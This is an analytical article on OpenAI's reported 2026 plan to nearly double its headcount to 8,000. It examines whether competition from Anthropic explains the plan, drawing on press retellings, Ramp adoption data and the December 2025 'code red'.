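# OpenAI's 2026 headcount expansion as a response to competition from Anthropic

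## The March 2026 hiring report and how it was told

On 21 March 2026 the Financial Times (FT), citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Other outlets soon repeated the story, and many of them said OpenAI was hiring to win back businesses that were choosing Anthropic, a younger rival. That explanation came partly from the FT's reporting and partly from other journalists' interpretation of it.

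OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, became the best-known AI company after releasing ChatGPT in 2022. Former OpenAI researchers had founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the year before. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic with his sister Daniela, its president. Early in 2026 OpenAI was still the larger business. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $25 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by RTÉ, while Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. But Anthropic was growing much faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which puts it at $27 billion or more by the end of March. The FT published its report around the time Anthropic's annualised revenue caught up with OpenAI's.

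### How AI companies sell to businesses

Individuals sign up for ChatGPT with very little selling, and Turner noted in *OpenAI Targets 8,000 Staff in Enterprise AI Push* that a large majority of its users bring in no revenue. Selling to enterprise customers, the companies and public bodies that pay for AI for their staff or products, takes more work. Someone has to negotiate a contract, connect the model to the customer's systems and teach employees to use it. Many customers stop after a pilot project, and RTÉ reported that OpenAI had teamed up with four of the world's largest consulting firms to get clients past that stage. The sums at stake are large. By April 2026, more than 1,000 customers were each spending at an annual rate of over $1 million with Anthropic, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

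Anthropic depended on business customers far more than OpenAI did. Morningstar put businesses at roughly 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. According to TechSpot's account of the FT article, they provided about 40 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in March 2026, and the company expected that share to reach half by the end of the year. This expected growth gave OpenAI a reason to court businesses apart from competition with any one rival.

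Anthropic's prices show how such companies charge. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, $20 for Claude Pro and $100 to $200 for Claude Max, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile of the company by the investment firm InterCapital. The largest source of revenue is the API (a connection between programs), through which a customer's own software sends text to the model. The customer pays for every token, a word or piece of a word, that goes in or comes out. Some customers also sign fixed-rate contracts that reserve capacity. For Claude Fable 5.1, a model from later in 2026, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, a job in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $30, more than a month of Claude Pro, and running it a thousand times costs $30,000.

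Metered charging accounts for much of the commercial interest in coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but a coding agent may read through a company's programs, make a change, run the tests, read the errors and try again, using tokens at every step. Morningstar attributed Anthropic's rising income to customers deploying more agents to complete more steps. Metered charging also has a drawback for the seller, because customers who see the bill may reduce their use. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* mentions organisations that had already cut back because of the cost.

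Programmers still adopted the new tools quickly. In February 2026, *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) described software engineers at major technology companies who said they had stopped writing code themselves. InterCapital put Claude Code's annualised revenue at $2.5 billion that month, up from $1 billion in November 2025. OpenAI's statement of 27 February, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), reported 1.6 million weekly Codex users, more than three times the number at the start of the year, and nine million paying business users of ChatGPT.

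Anthropic had the stronger position in this market before the hiring report, although the best-known figure comes from an interested party, the Anthropic investor Menlo Ventures. Its November 2025 survey of 495 decision-makers at American enterprises put Anthropic's share of the coding category at 54 per cent, according to AllMind. Fortune's *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business* (2025) lists skill at coding and an emphasis on AI safety among the reasons business customers preferred Anthropic.

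### What the Financial Times reported

Bloomberg's version of the story, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026), reports that the FT's two sources had direct knowledge of the hiring plan. Most of the new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI had also taken new offices in San Francisco, bringing its space there to more than one million square feet. TechSpot, citing the same story, also gave a hiring pace of about a dozen people a day and described a plan to recruit specialists for what people inside OpenAI called "technical ambassadorship". These specialists would help business customers make better use of OpenAI's tools.

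Growing from 4,500 to 8,000 employees would be a 78 per cent increase. Most outlets wrote "nearly double", which is fair, though the People Matters headline, *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026*, is more precise. Both figures are total headcount, so OpenAI would have to hire more than 3,500 people to reach 8,000, because it would also need to replace those who leave.

It is harder to judge how firm the plan was. Reuters said in its first short item, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026, FT reports* (Palyekar, 2026), that it could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately reply to Bloomberg. An OpenAI spokesman did talk to the FT, but the remarks that other outlets reproduced neither confirm nor deny the figure of 8,000. They concern whether card payments recorded by the firm Ramp can show which AI company is winning business customers.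 The spokesman called that idea "insane" and, in the longer quotation printed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Beefs Up Staff to Take on Claude*, compared it to estimating the world's lemon sales from a child's lemonade stand. Futurism sensibly wrote of plans to double the headcount "if confirmed".

In July 2026, OpenAI announced plans to more than triple its staff in Dublin, its European headquarters, to 350, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). The plan is consistent with fast hiring, but it is weak evidence for the overall target of 8,000, because 350 is less than a twentieth of that number.

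### Which rival, according to whom

The retellings agree closely on the numbers and the departments. They part company over whom OpenAI was hiring against.

Several reports name Anthropic alone. New Kerala's *OpenAI eyes 8,000 workforce amid rising AI competition*, a close paraphrase of the FT, says the company is expanding as it "seeks to regain ground from rival Anthropic". PYMNTS reported more loosely that the expansion was happening while OpenAI stepped up its focus on business customers and took on Anthropic, but its headline made this the purpose of the expansion. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) is more careful. It connects the hiring to OpenAI's push to sell to businesses and mentions the loss of customers to Anthropic in a separate sentence, which says only that card data "suggests" it.

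Bloomberg described the competition more broadly. Tetley wrote that OpenAI was seeking to fend off companies "such as Anthropic PBC and Alphabet Inc.'s Google", and cited the FT for this motive. Turner named the same two companies. Palyekar's Reuters item gave no motive and named no rival. The next day, Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026) carried a longer Reuters text under a summary line that identified the competition as Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and did not mention Anthropic.

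Bloomberg and New Kerala may both have reported the FT article accurately. According to TechSpot, the article quoted an OpenAI investor who worried about a "no man's land" between Google's enormous reach among consumers and Anthropic's hold on businesses. An outlet with space for one sentence of explanation could name either competitor, and its readers would get a considerably different account depending on which it chose.

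Other differences look like copying errors. Tetley wrote, without attributing the point to the FT, that OpenAI's plans came amid a race with Anthropic and Microsoft for corporate customers. ITdaily's *OpenAI aims to expand workforce to 8,000 employees* named the same two competitors but presented this as the FT's own explanation. Bloomberg's background was probably misattributed to the FT as the story was repeated. Most outlets also reported that first-time buyers of AI chose Anthropic three times as often as OpenAI, whereas Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* said they were "70 percent more likely" to choose Anthropic, which would be 1.7 times as often.

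Some outlets gave other reasons for the hiring. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* suggests that much of it "likely" has to do with Frontier, OpenAI's platform for putting AI agents into a company's daily work, because installing it requires developers at the customer's site. This is a reasonable guess, and it does not depend on competition from Anthropic. Capacity's *OpenAI to double workforce to 8,000 amid industry layoffs* (2026) contrasted the plan with job cuts at Amazon, Meta, Oracle and others. It also recalled the "code red" of December 2025, OpenAI's internal label for an emergency that takes staff and computing power from other projects. Capacity linked that emergency to advances by competitors including Google's Gemini, and also listed Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek among OpenAI's challengers. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep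 Pace with Competitors* says the recruitment "reportedly follows" the code red, but the fact that it came more than three months later does not show that the code red caused it.

### From a change of strategy to a hiring plan

Nobody quoted in these accounts gives Anthropic as the reason for adding 3,500 people. The closest is a person with knowledge of the matter, quoted by Futurism from the FT, who said that "all of a sudden, [OpenAI] kind of rotated on its axis". Futurism introduced the quote with a paraphrase attributing the shift to the unexpected success of coding models such as Anthropic's. The remark supports the claim that Anthropic's success changed OpenAI's strategy, but it doesn't show how many people OpenAI thought the new strategy required.

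The same limit applies to the strongest evidence from OpenAI's management. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that executives called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call" as they prepared to cut lower-priority projects. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff in the same month that they must not miss the moment because of "side quests". In the passage PYMNTS quoted, she stressed productivity "on the business front" and named no competitor. A firm that drops side projects can move the people who worked on them to its main business and does not have to grow its headcount by three quarters.

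The link between the strategy and the headcount is therefore an inference, and some outlets were more open about this than others. Engadget wrote that OpenAI was "likely" trying to step up the competition with Anthropic. More often, writers linked the hiring to the rivalry with "as", which can mean "because" or "while". The inference is plausible because a company losing business customers would want sales staff and technical ambassadors, and the FT's sources said the plan included both. But they said it also included research and product development staff, whom OpenAI would need to compete with Google or to serve ChatGPT's individual users.

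OpenAI rejected the idea that outsiders could see it losing enterprise customers. Its spokesman did so by attacking the Ramp data, and in May a spokesperson made the same argument in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), saying that OpenAI's large engagements are not ones "where customers pay with a credit card". Neither reply offered another reason for the hiring.

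OpenAI had other possible reasons to expand. On 27 February, three weeks before the FT report, it had announced $110 billion of new investment, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and a company with that much capital can afford to hire regardless of who its rivals are. It also faced competition from Google. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), Google became the laboratory to beat after the autumn of 2025, and Anthropic took over that position only by the spring, once its coding tool had spread. In April, some investors told the FT that OpenAI's changes of direction could leave it vulnerable to both Anthropic and a "resurgent Google", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). One early backer asked why the owner of ChatGPT was talking about "enterprise and code". Sarah Friar, the chief financial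 officer, answered that the idea of investors not supporting the strategy "defies the facts".

The prospect of a public listing added pressure to earn revenue from any source. Investors expected OpenAI to list as early as 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* that by December, with the listing now planned for 2027, a memo from Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding aim.

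Anthropic could still have affected the plan in several ways. If it caused the expansion, OpenAI would have stayed much smaller without a rival taking its business customers, and those losses should be large and early enough to have prompted a decision of this size. Alternatively, the new capital may have made an expansion likely anyway, and Anthropic shifted it towards sales staff, coding products and technical ambassadors. The mix of jobs is the best guide to whether this happened. A third possibility is that OpenAI would eventually have needed a large business sales force, and the rivalry explains only why it started building one in 2026.

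## How many business customers OpenAI was losing to Anthropic

Most outlets that described OpenAI as losing business customers relied on the Ramp AI Index. Ramp is an American firm that issues company cards and pays bills for its clients, and its economists use those payments to estimate how many businesses buy from each AI company every month. When the FT published its report, the latest edition of the index covered February 2026. OpenAI still had more customers than Anthropic in Ramp's sample, but its lead had halved in two months.

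### How Ramp counts customers

Ramp started the index in 2025 as an alternative to surveys, whose questions about AI it considered unclear. Ramp's software reads the seller's name and the itemised lines on receipts and bills. Ramp (2025) counts a business as having adopted AI in a given month if it pays for any AI product or service that month. Ramp (2026) keeps that definition and applies it to card payments, invoices and bank transfers. The adoption rate for OpenAI or Anthropic is the share of businesses in the sample that paid that company during the month.

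A payment is firmer evidence than a manager's answer to a vague question, but a count of paying businesses leaves out a lot. A dental practice with one $20 subscription counts as much as a bank with a contract worth millions. The count excludes free accounts and accounts that employees pay for themselves. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds that a company may pay for a subscription its staff rarely use. A business that pays both OpenAI and Anthropic counts towards both providers' rates, so these do not add up to the overall rate, as *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) explains.

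### Lost customers and missed customers

In February 2026, 24.4 per cent of the businesses in the sample paid Anthropic, up from about 4 per cent a year earlier, according to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*. The share paying OpenAI fell by 1.5 percentage points that month, the largest monthly fall Ramp had recorded for any AI model company. The table gives the rates as Ramp first published them, except for OpenAI's February rate, which is calculated from that fall. The March figures came out after the FT's report.

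| Month | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic | OpenAI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 36.8% | 16.7% | 20.1 |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% | 16.4 |
| February 2026 | 34.4% | 24.4% | 10.0 |
| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% | 4.6 |

Ramp had about 50,000 business clients at the time, which implies that OpenAI lost a net total of roughly 1,200 of them between December and February, while Anthropic gained about 3,850. Even if all 1,200 had switched to Anthropic, they would explain less than a third of its growth.

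OpenAI's decline was also recent. On Ramp's figures, it had lasted only two months when the FT reported the hiring plan. VentureBeat (2026) put OpenAI's share of Ramp's clients at roughly 32 per cent in April 2025, which is lower than its share in February 2026. VentureBeat also wrote that the share peaked near 36.5 per cent in mid-2025 and then declined slowly, but the December figure was higher, at 36.8 per cent.

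In *Anthropic's breakout month*, which covers January, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, ruled out large-scale switching from OpenAI to Anthropic. About 4 per cent of customers cancelled each month at both companies, and departures on that scale would have raised OpenAI's rate. About 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI. About 16 per cent of all businesses in the sample paid both companies, up from 8 per cent a year earlier.

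In January, about 45 per cent of OpenAI's customers in the sample also paid Anthropic, and only about 4 per cent of businesses paid Anthropic but not OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) reported that 79 per cent of OpenAI's customers also paid Anthropic, but that was the share of Anthropic's customers who also paid OpenAI. Axios' figure cannot be right, because 79 per cent of OpenAI's customers would be 28 per cent of the sample, and only 19.5 per cent paid Anthropic at all.

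Kharazian's argument from cancellations is sound, but cancellations don't include customers who stay with OpenAI and spend less. A firm that keeps ten ChatGPT subscriptions for its marketing staff and moves its programmers to Claude Code still counts as an OpenAI customer. Outright switching may also have become more common later in the spring. In May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor, though that figure covers all vendors, not just OpenAI.

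### The contest for first-time buyers

The most widely repeated figure in March concerned businesses buying AI for the first time. Ramp reported that Anthropic won about 70 per cent of those choosing between it and OpenAI, which Ramp called a complete reversal of 2025. Engadget misread that share as "70 percent more likely". A split of 70 to 30 means that buyers chose Anthropic about 2.3 times as often as OpenAI (70 ÷ 30), whereas "70 percent more likely" would mean a split of about 63 to 37. The FT's "three times" implies 75 to 25, a little more than Ramp's figure supports.

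Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), published three days before the FT's report, also used Ramp data but gave a different measure, putting Anthropic's share of first-time buyers' spending at more than 73 per cent. If both figures cover the same businesses and weeks, the average new Anthropic customer spent about 16 per cent more than the average new OpenAI customer. According to Axios, OpenAI led by 60 to 40 in early December, and the two were level in early January. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) also dates Anthropic's lead among first-time buyers to early January.

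That was early enough to influence a hiring plan reported in late March. But few businesses were buying AI for the first time by then. The share paying for any AI rose only 0.8 points in February, from 46.8 to 47.6 per cent, while Anthropic's rate rose 4.9 points. Most of Anthropic's new customers must already have been paying another provider, and the January overlap suggests that many were paying OpenAI. The win rate is better treated as a warning that OpenAI could miss out on future customers than as a measure of how many it had already lost.

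### OpenAI's objection to the data

The OpenAI spokesman who called it "insane" to judge market share from Ramp's data argued to the FT, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that the biggest customers "do not pay for multimillion dollar contracts with a credit card" and that most of them are probably not Ramp clients.

Ramp counts bills as well as card payments, and it states that invoices make up most of the payment volume on its platform, so the objection about credit cards is wrong. The objection about who uses Ramp is much stronger, because the sample excludes any corporation that pays OpenAI through its own accounts department. Ramp names Stripe, Shopify and Visa among its clients, but it classes any business with 100 or more employees as large, so good results among "large" businesses are weak evidence about multinationals.

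The sample also leans towards companies that adopt technology early. Ramp acknowledges that its clients grow faster than the average American business and are more "tech-forward", although software start-ups make up less than a tenth of its active customers and its clients include builders, schools and churches. In March 2026, 50.4 per cent of its clients paid for AI, while the latest Census Bureau survey estimate was 18.9 per cent. The figures differ partly because the two ask different questions, and Ramp argues that the Census Bureau undercounts. But if early adopters were the first to prefer Claude, the sample would exaggerate how far that preference had spread.

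Ramp later gave OpenAI's complaint some support. Its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced changes to its method to "better capture enterprise spend" on the two companies. The revised figures imply a rate of 39.6 per cent for OpenAI in April 2026, 7.3 points above the number Ramp first published, while Anthropic's rate rises by 4.1 points. The old method had missed customers of both companies, but more of OpenAI's. If the same was true in February, OpenAI's lead was wider than the ten points reported at the time.

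According to the newsletter The Changelog (2026), the research firm IDC surveyed more than 1,000 organisations in March 2026 and found the opposite of what Ramp found. This second-hand report is weak evidence, but one would expect such a disagreement if OpenAI was stronger outside Ramp's client base.

Anthropic appears to have overtaken OpenAI in business revenue by mid-March, although more businesses were paying OpenAI. Axios put OpenAI on pace at that time for $25 billion in annual revenue and Anthropic for $19 billion. TechSpot and Morningstar reported that businesses supplied about 40 per cent of OpenAI's revenue and 80 per cent of Anthropic's, which would mean that OpenAI was earning about $10 billion a year from businesses and Anthropic about $15 billion. This estimate doesn't depend on Ramp's sample, but it is rough because the percentages come from different months and the two companies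 may not count revenue the same way.

Fortune (2026) described a graph, from research OpenAI released in August 2026, of how much text OpenAI's models produced for enterprise customers. The total was almost flat from about October to December 2025, then climbed steeply from January. Use of OpenAI's products inside businesses was therefore growing fast in the same weeks that its adoption rate was slipping in Ramp's data. OpenAI was losing new buyers while the customers it had kept were using far more, which gave managers planning for 8,000 employees two reasons to want more people who work with customers.

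### An estimate from an Anthropic investor

The other widely circulated figures came from Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic and therefore an interest in making the company look strong. In *2025*, the firm's annual report on AI in business, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of enterprise spending on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. They asked survey respondents what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, weighted the answers by company size, and checked the results against published financial figures.

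These shares cover only spending through the API. Menlo places ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's subscription for large organisations, in a separate $7.2 billion category of workplace assistants and does not divide that category between suppliers. OpenAI's 27 per cent share therefore leaves out much of what it sells to businesses. The comparison does capture software development, Anthropic's strongest area, well because programmers' tools use the API heavily.

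By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's large loss of market share was over nearly eight months before the FT reported the hiring plan. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) put OpenAI's share of this market at 50 per cent at the end of 2023 and 25 per cent by July 2025, when Anthropic had 32 per cent. Between July and the end of the year, Anthropic gained another eight points and OpenAI gained two, a change small enough to be survey error, while suppliers outside the top three lost eleven. Developers seem to have moved to Anthropic first, in 2024 and early 2025, while OpenAI was still adding ordinary business subscribers among Ramp's customers faster than any other supplier.

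In Menlo's figures, Google's share of API spending rose from 7 to 21 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and Google accounted for a third of the share that it and Anthropic gained together. But only 4.7 per cent of businesses in Ramp's data paid Google for AI in February. Kharazian notes that Gemini comes at no extra cost with Google's office software, so a business can use it every day without Ramp counting it. Ramp's index is therefore a poor guide to whether Anthropic or Google was the greater threat to OpenAI, although journalists used it to explain why OpenAI was hiring to compete with Anthropic.

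### Why businesses chose Claude, and what more staff could change

The most common explanation for Anthropic's growth is Claude Code. VentureBeat attributed much of the growth to it, and Axios credited it with lifting adoption in January. Menlo's figures fit this account. Menlo gave Anthropic 54 per cent of the coding market, up from 42 per cent six months earlier, and OpenAI 21 per cent. It also found that company departments spent more on AI for coding than for any other use.

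Kharazian doubted that quality alone explained Anthropic's growth. In Kharazian's judgement, Claude Code and Codex were roughly comparable by March. Codex was cheaper and arguably ahead on some benchmarks. Anthropic lacked the computing power to meet demand, so it limited usage on every plan, but its number of business customers still grew faster than ever.

One explanation is that Codex caught up too late. According to Menlo, Anthropic's models led the coding leaderboards from June 2024, which gave engineers well over a year to get used to them. Kharazian says Anthropic was popular first with engineers and with "the 'AI guy' on your team", who then brought it to their colleagues. Menlo's survey suggests that this route matters more in AI. Purchases that began with individual users accounted for 27 per cent of spending on AI applications, against 7 per cent for traditional software. Cursor,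 a coding tool, reached $200 million in revenue before it hired a single salesperson for large customers.

Kharazian also wondered whether Anthropic had become "cool", noting that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had both started using Claude. Kharazian offered this as a "maybe", and two famous users are weak evidence about what companies buy.

Both had taken it up during the backlash over OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, and the department blacklisted the company. OpenAI then agreed to supply its own models and announced the contract in February 2026. Users rallied behind Anthropic, and VentureBeat reports that Claude briefly passed ChatGPT on the App Store.

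The timing suggests that the contract was not a main cause of OpenAI's trouble with businesses. Anthropic had taken the lead among first-time buyers in early January, before OpenAI announced the deal. OpenAI's adoption rate at Ramp also rose by 0.8 points in March, when it should have fallen if the backlash had driven away many companies. Anthropic's rate rose by 6.2 points that month, so the backlash may well have brought it new customers, but few of them seem to have dropped OpenAI.

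More staff would help with some of these causes but do little about others. Researchers and engineers can improve Codex, but if it was already as good as Claude Code and cheaper, improving it further might not have been enough. Engineers who had chosen Claude for themselves would be harder to win over, and Cursor's example suggests that a bigger sales force is not the obvious way to do it. Hiring does little to repair a reputation damaged by a military contract. The customers Anthropic was turning away for lack of computing power would go to whichever company had enough chips to serve them.

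Sales staff and technical ambassadors are most useful to very large companies that had not yet chosen a model. Several Fortune 500 executives told Axios in March that they did not want to settle on one yet because the technology was changing so fast. These companies can still be persuaded, and they may need help getting a system working. But OpenAI said Ramp's figures leave out these customers. The best evidence that OpenAI was losing ground comes from businesses that can sign up for Claude without talking to anyone, while much of the reported hiring was for staff who serve customers too large to buy that way.

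## From the December 2025 "code red" to the turn towards business customers

OpenAI changed its priorities twice in the four months before the hiring report. In December 2025, Altman moved staff from other projects onto ChatGPT, mainly because Google was catching up. In March 2026, Simo told employees that the company would focus on coding and business customers, and called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". Accounts of the hiring plan often merge the two episodes, suggesting that OpenAI had been treating competition from Anthropic as an emergency since December.

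### The memo of 1 December

The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported the contents of Altman's memo within a day, and unnamed people described them to other outlets. OpenAI declined to comment. A code red is the highest of OpenAI's three alert levels, according to *Four key questions about OpenAI vs Google* (Oreskovic, 2025).

"We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). He wanted it to respond faster, work more reliably, adapt more to each user and answer a wider range of questions. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* also lists image generation. None of these aims was specific to business customers.

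OpenAI planned to draw the extra effort from people it already employed. A person familiar with the memo described it as a call for a "surge", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI asked some employees in advertising, AI agents and shopping to spend more of their time on ChatGPT, according to the full text of that report in NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push, Reveals Internal Memo*. Altman also encouraged temporary transfers between teams and planned a daily call for those responsible.

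In the memo, Altman put off their previous projects: advertising, agents for shopping and health care, and Pulse, an assistant that picks out items of interest for each user every day. He wrote that OpenAI would not scrap this work. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) pointed out that the delay had a cost, because OpenAI was counting on advertising and online shopping for revenue.

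Kahn and colleagues also reported that the code red would last eight weeks and end in late January with a product release. OpenAI launched its GPT-5.2 model in mid-December and an image generator on 16 December. Simo told reporters that work on GPT-5.2 had begun months earlier, but that the extra resources had helped with the launch.

### Google's part and Anthropic's

Most accounts give Google as the cause. It had released Gemini 3 to very good reviews about two weeks before the memo. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman had warned staff in an earlier message of "temporary economic headwinds" and "rough vibes" because of Google's revival. AFP's *OpenAI declares ChatGPT 'code red' over stiff competition* (2025) also singles out Google among the competitors.

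ChatGPT was still well ahead. Google reported 650 million monthly Gemini users, up from 450 million in July, while OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, which is a stricter measure. Kahn and colleagues also cite estimates that Gemini's website visits rose by 14.3 per cent in November to 1.35 billion, while ChatGPT's fell from about 6 billion to 5.84 billion. Gemini's growth was the better reason for concern, because November is a day shorter than October, which alone would reduce visits by about 3 per cent, enough to explain ChatGPT's fall.

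Some outlets also mentioned Anthropic. MacRumors, following The Information, wrote that Altman did not want ChatGPT to fall behind Google and Anthropic, and SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 the week before. But the improvements Altman ordered, such as better image generation and a more personal chatbot, would have done little to help OpenAI compete with Anthropic. A programmer choosing between Codex and Claude Code does not need either. Google was attracting users with its image generator, Nano Banana, but Anthropic had stayed out of image generation.

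OpenAI kept working on coding during the code red. It focused GPT-5.2 on coding and other professional tasks, according to 凤凰网科技's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), a Chinese account of a later Wall Street Journal article. The model had already been in development for months, so the memo cannot have been the reason for that focus.

Google also threatened OpenAI's sales to businesses. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google's models overtook OpenAI's in raw performance, it was "basically going to kill OpenAI's API business". The researcher also thought Google might give Gemini away and destroy OpenAI's consumer subscriptions. This is one former employee's opinion, but if it is right, even OpenAI's hiring for the business side could have been partly a response to Google.

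### The all-hands meeting in March

The Wall Street Journal reported on Simo's meeting with staff on Monday 16 March, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. That was five days before the FT published the hiring figures. "We are very much acting as if it's a code red," Simo said, according to Quartz. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* treats this as a renewed code red. Simo's wording was looser, and the accounts of the meeting mention no end date or daily calls like those of December.

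The complaint was that OpenAI had launched too much at once. In 2025 it released Sora, an app for generating and sharing videos, and the Atlas web browser. It also added shopping to ChatGPT and began work on a device with the designer Jony Ive. Altman had compared this approach to "betting on a series of startups", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. Current and former employees told the Journal that the approach had left them without a clear direction. Managers moved computing power between teams at short notice, and the Sora team sat in the research department although it ran a consumer app. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’* quotes Simo saying that "fragmentation has been slowing us down".

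When Simo spoke, Altman and Mark Chen, the head of research, were still deciding what to cut. The first cut was Sora. The Journal had reported a plan to move video generation into ChatGPT, but on 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app and not offer video in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The other decisions became public over several months, in reports including The Information's *Why OpenAI’s Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast* and Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch*.

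| Project | After the December memo | After the March meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Delayed | Tests under way |
| Shopping | Shopping agents delayed | Product browsing kept, handling of purchases scaled back |
| Sora | Not among the reported delays | Closed |
| Erotica in ChatGPT | Not among the reported delays | On hold indefinitely |
| Atlas browser | Not among the reported delays | Retired in July |
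| Consumer device | Not among the reported delays | Continued |

OpenAI intended the cuts to benefit coding tools and products for business customers. Simo reported that Codex had passed two million weekly users, about four times as many as in January. OpenAI also planned a "superapp" combining ChatGPT, Codex and web browsing. It later merged the product and computing teams behind ChatGPT and Codex, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026).

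In early April, OpenAI departed from the new discipline by buying TBPN, a daily technology podcast, in a deal Simo herself had led. The Information reported that some employees thought the news was a late April Fools' joke.

There is good evidence that Anthropic caused OpenAI's turn towards coding and business customers. Simo spoke of a "wake-up call", and the Wall Street Journal later wrote that OpenAI "abruptly pivoted" after falling behind Anthropic in coding tools for businesses (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Shocking No One, Fidji Simo, Would-Be Usurper, Is Out at OpenAI*, 2026). According to eWeek, Altman told TIME in August that OpenAI "clearly had some missteps", including in product direction.

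The individual cuts are weaker evidence, because OpenAI had other reasons for them. Axios described Sora as an unprofitable app that used a lot of computing power. It had also drawn complaints from the estates of dead celebrities, and closing it removed a source of copyright claims before a public listing. OpenAI might well have dropped it without pressure from Anthropic.

### One policy or two

In both episodes, OpenAI held back some projects to focus on others. The December memo prioritized ChatGPT, the consumer product Google threatened most, for a planned eight weeks, even though this meant moving staff off the advertising team and postponing revenue. The March plan prioritized revenue from businesses, a market in which Anthropic was ahead, and had no announced end.

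OpenAI's agreement with Disney is the best sign that managers had not settled on the March strategy in December. Within about two weeks of the memo, OpenAI announced that Disney's characters would appear in its products and that Disney would invest $1 billion. By August it was winding the partnership down. A company that had decided to concentrate on coding and business customers would have had little reason to sign such a deal. Tech Brew also observed that OpenAI's launches seemed to continue at the same pace after the code red.

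OpenAI seems to have acted more from habit than policy in responding to whichever rival was gaining at the time, Google in December and Anthropic in March. According to Kahn and colleagues, it had declared earlier code reds over the Chinese company DeepSeek and over Claude. A person briefed on the company's thinking told them that Altman treats a new competitor like a "pandemic", to be fought before it spreads.

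The December code red is a poor explanation for a plan to hire thousands of people. It relied on temporary transfers and was due to end in January, and no company can recruit and train a large workforce in eight weeks. The code red may have exposed a staff shortage, since OpenAI had to take people off advertising to improve its main product, but that shortage would have affected every department, whichever rival was gaining.

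The March strategy explains some of the hiring. Closing Sora frees video-generation researchers, but few of them would make good salespeople or technical ambassadors. If OpenAI wanted many more people to work with business customers, it had to hire from outside. The strategy explains the planned growth in research less well, because new researchers would have to share chips with the existing ones. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI lacked the computing power for even its two highest priorities.

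The hiring plan also probably did not begin with the March meeting. When Simo spoke, executives had not yet chosen which projects to cut, but the FT's sources could already give a year-end headcount target, and OpenAI had taken more office space. The change of strategy and the hiring plan more likely came from the same planning over the winter, when Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI among first-time buyers in Ramp's data.

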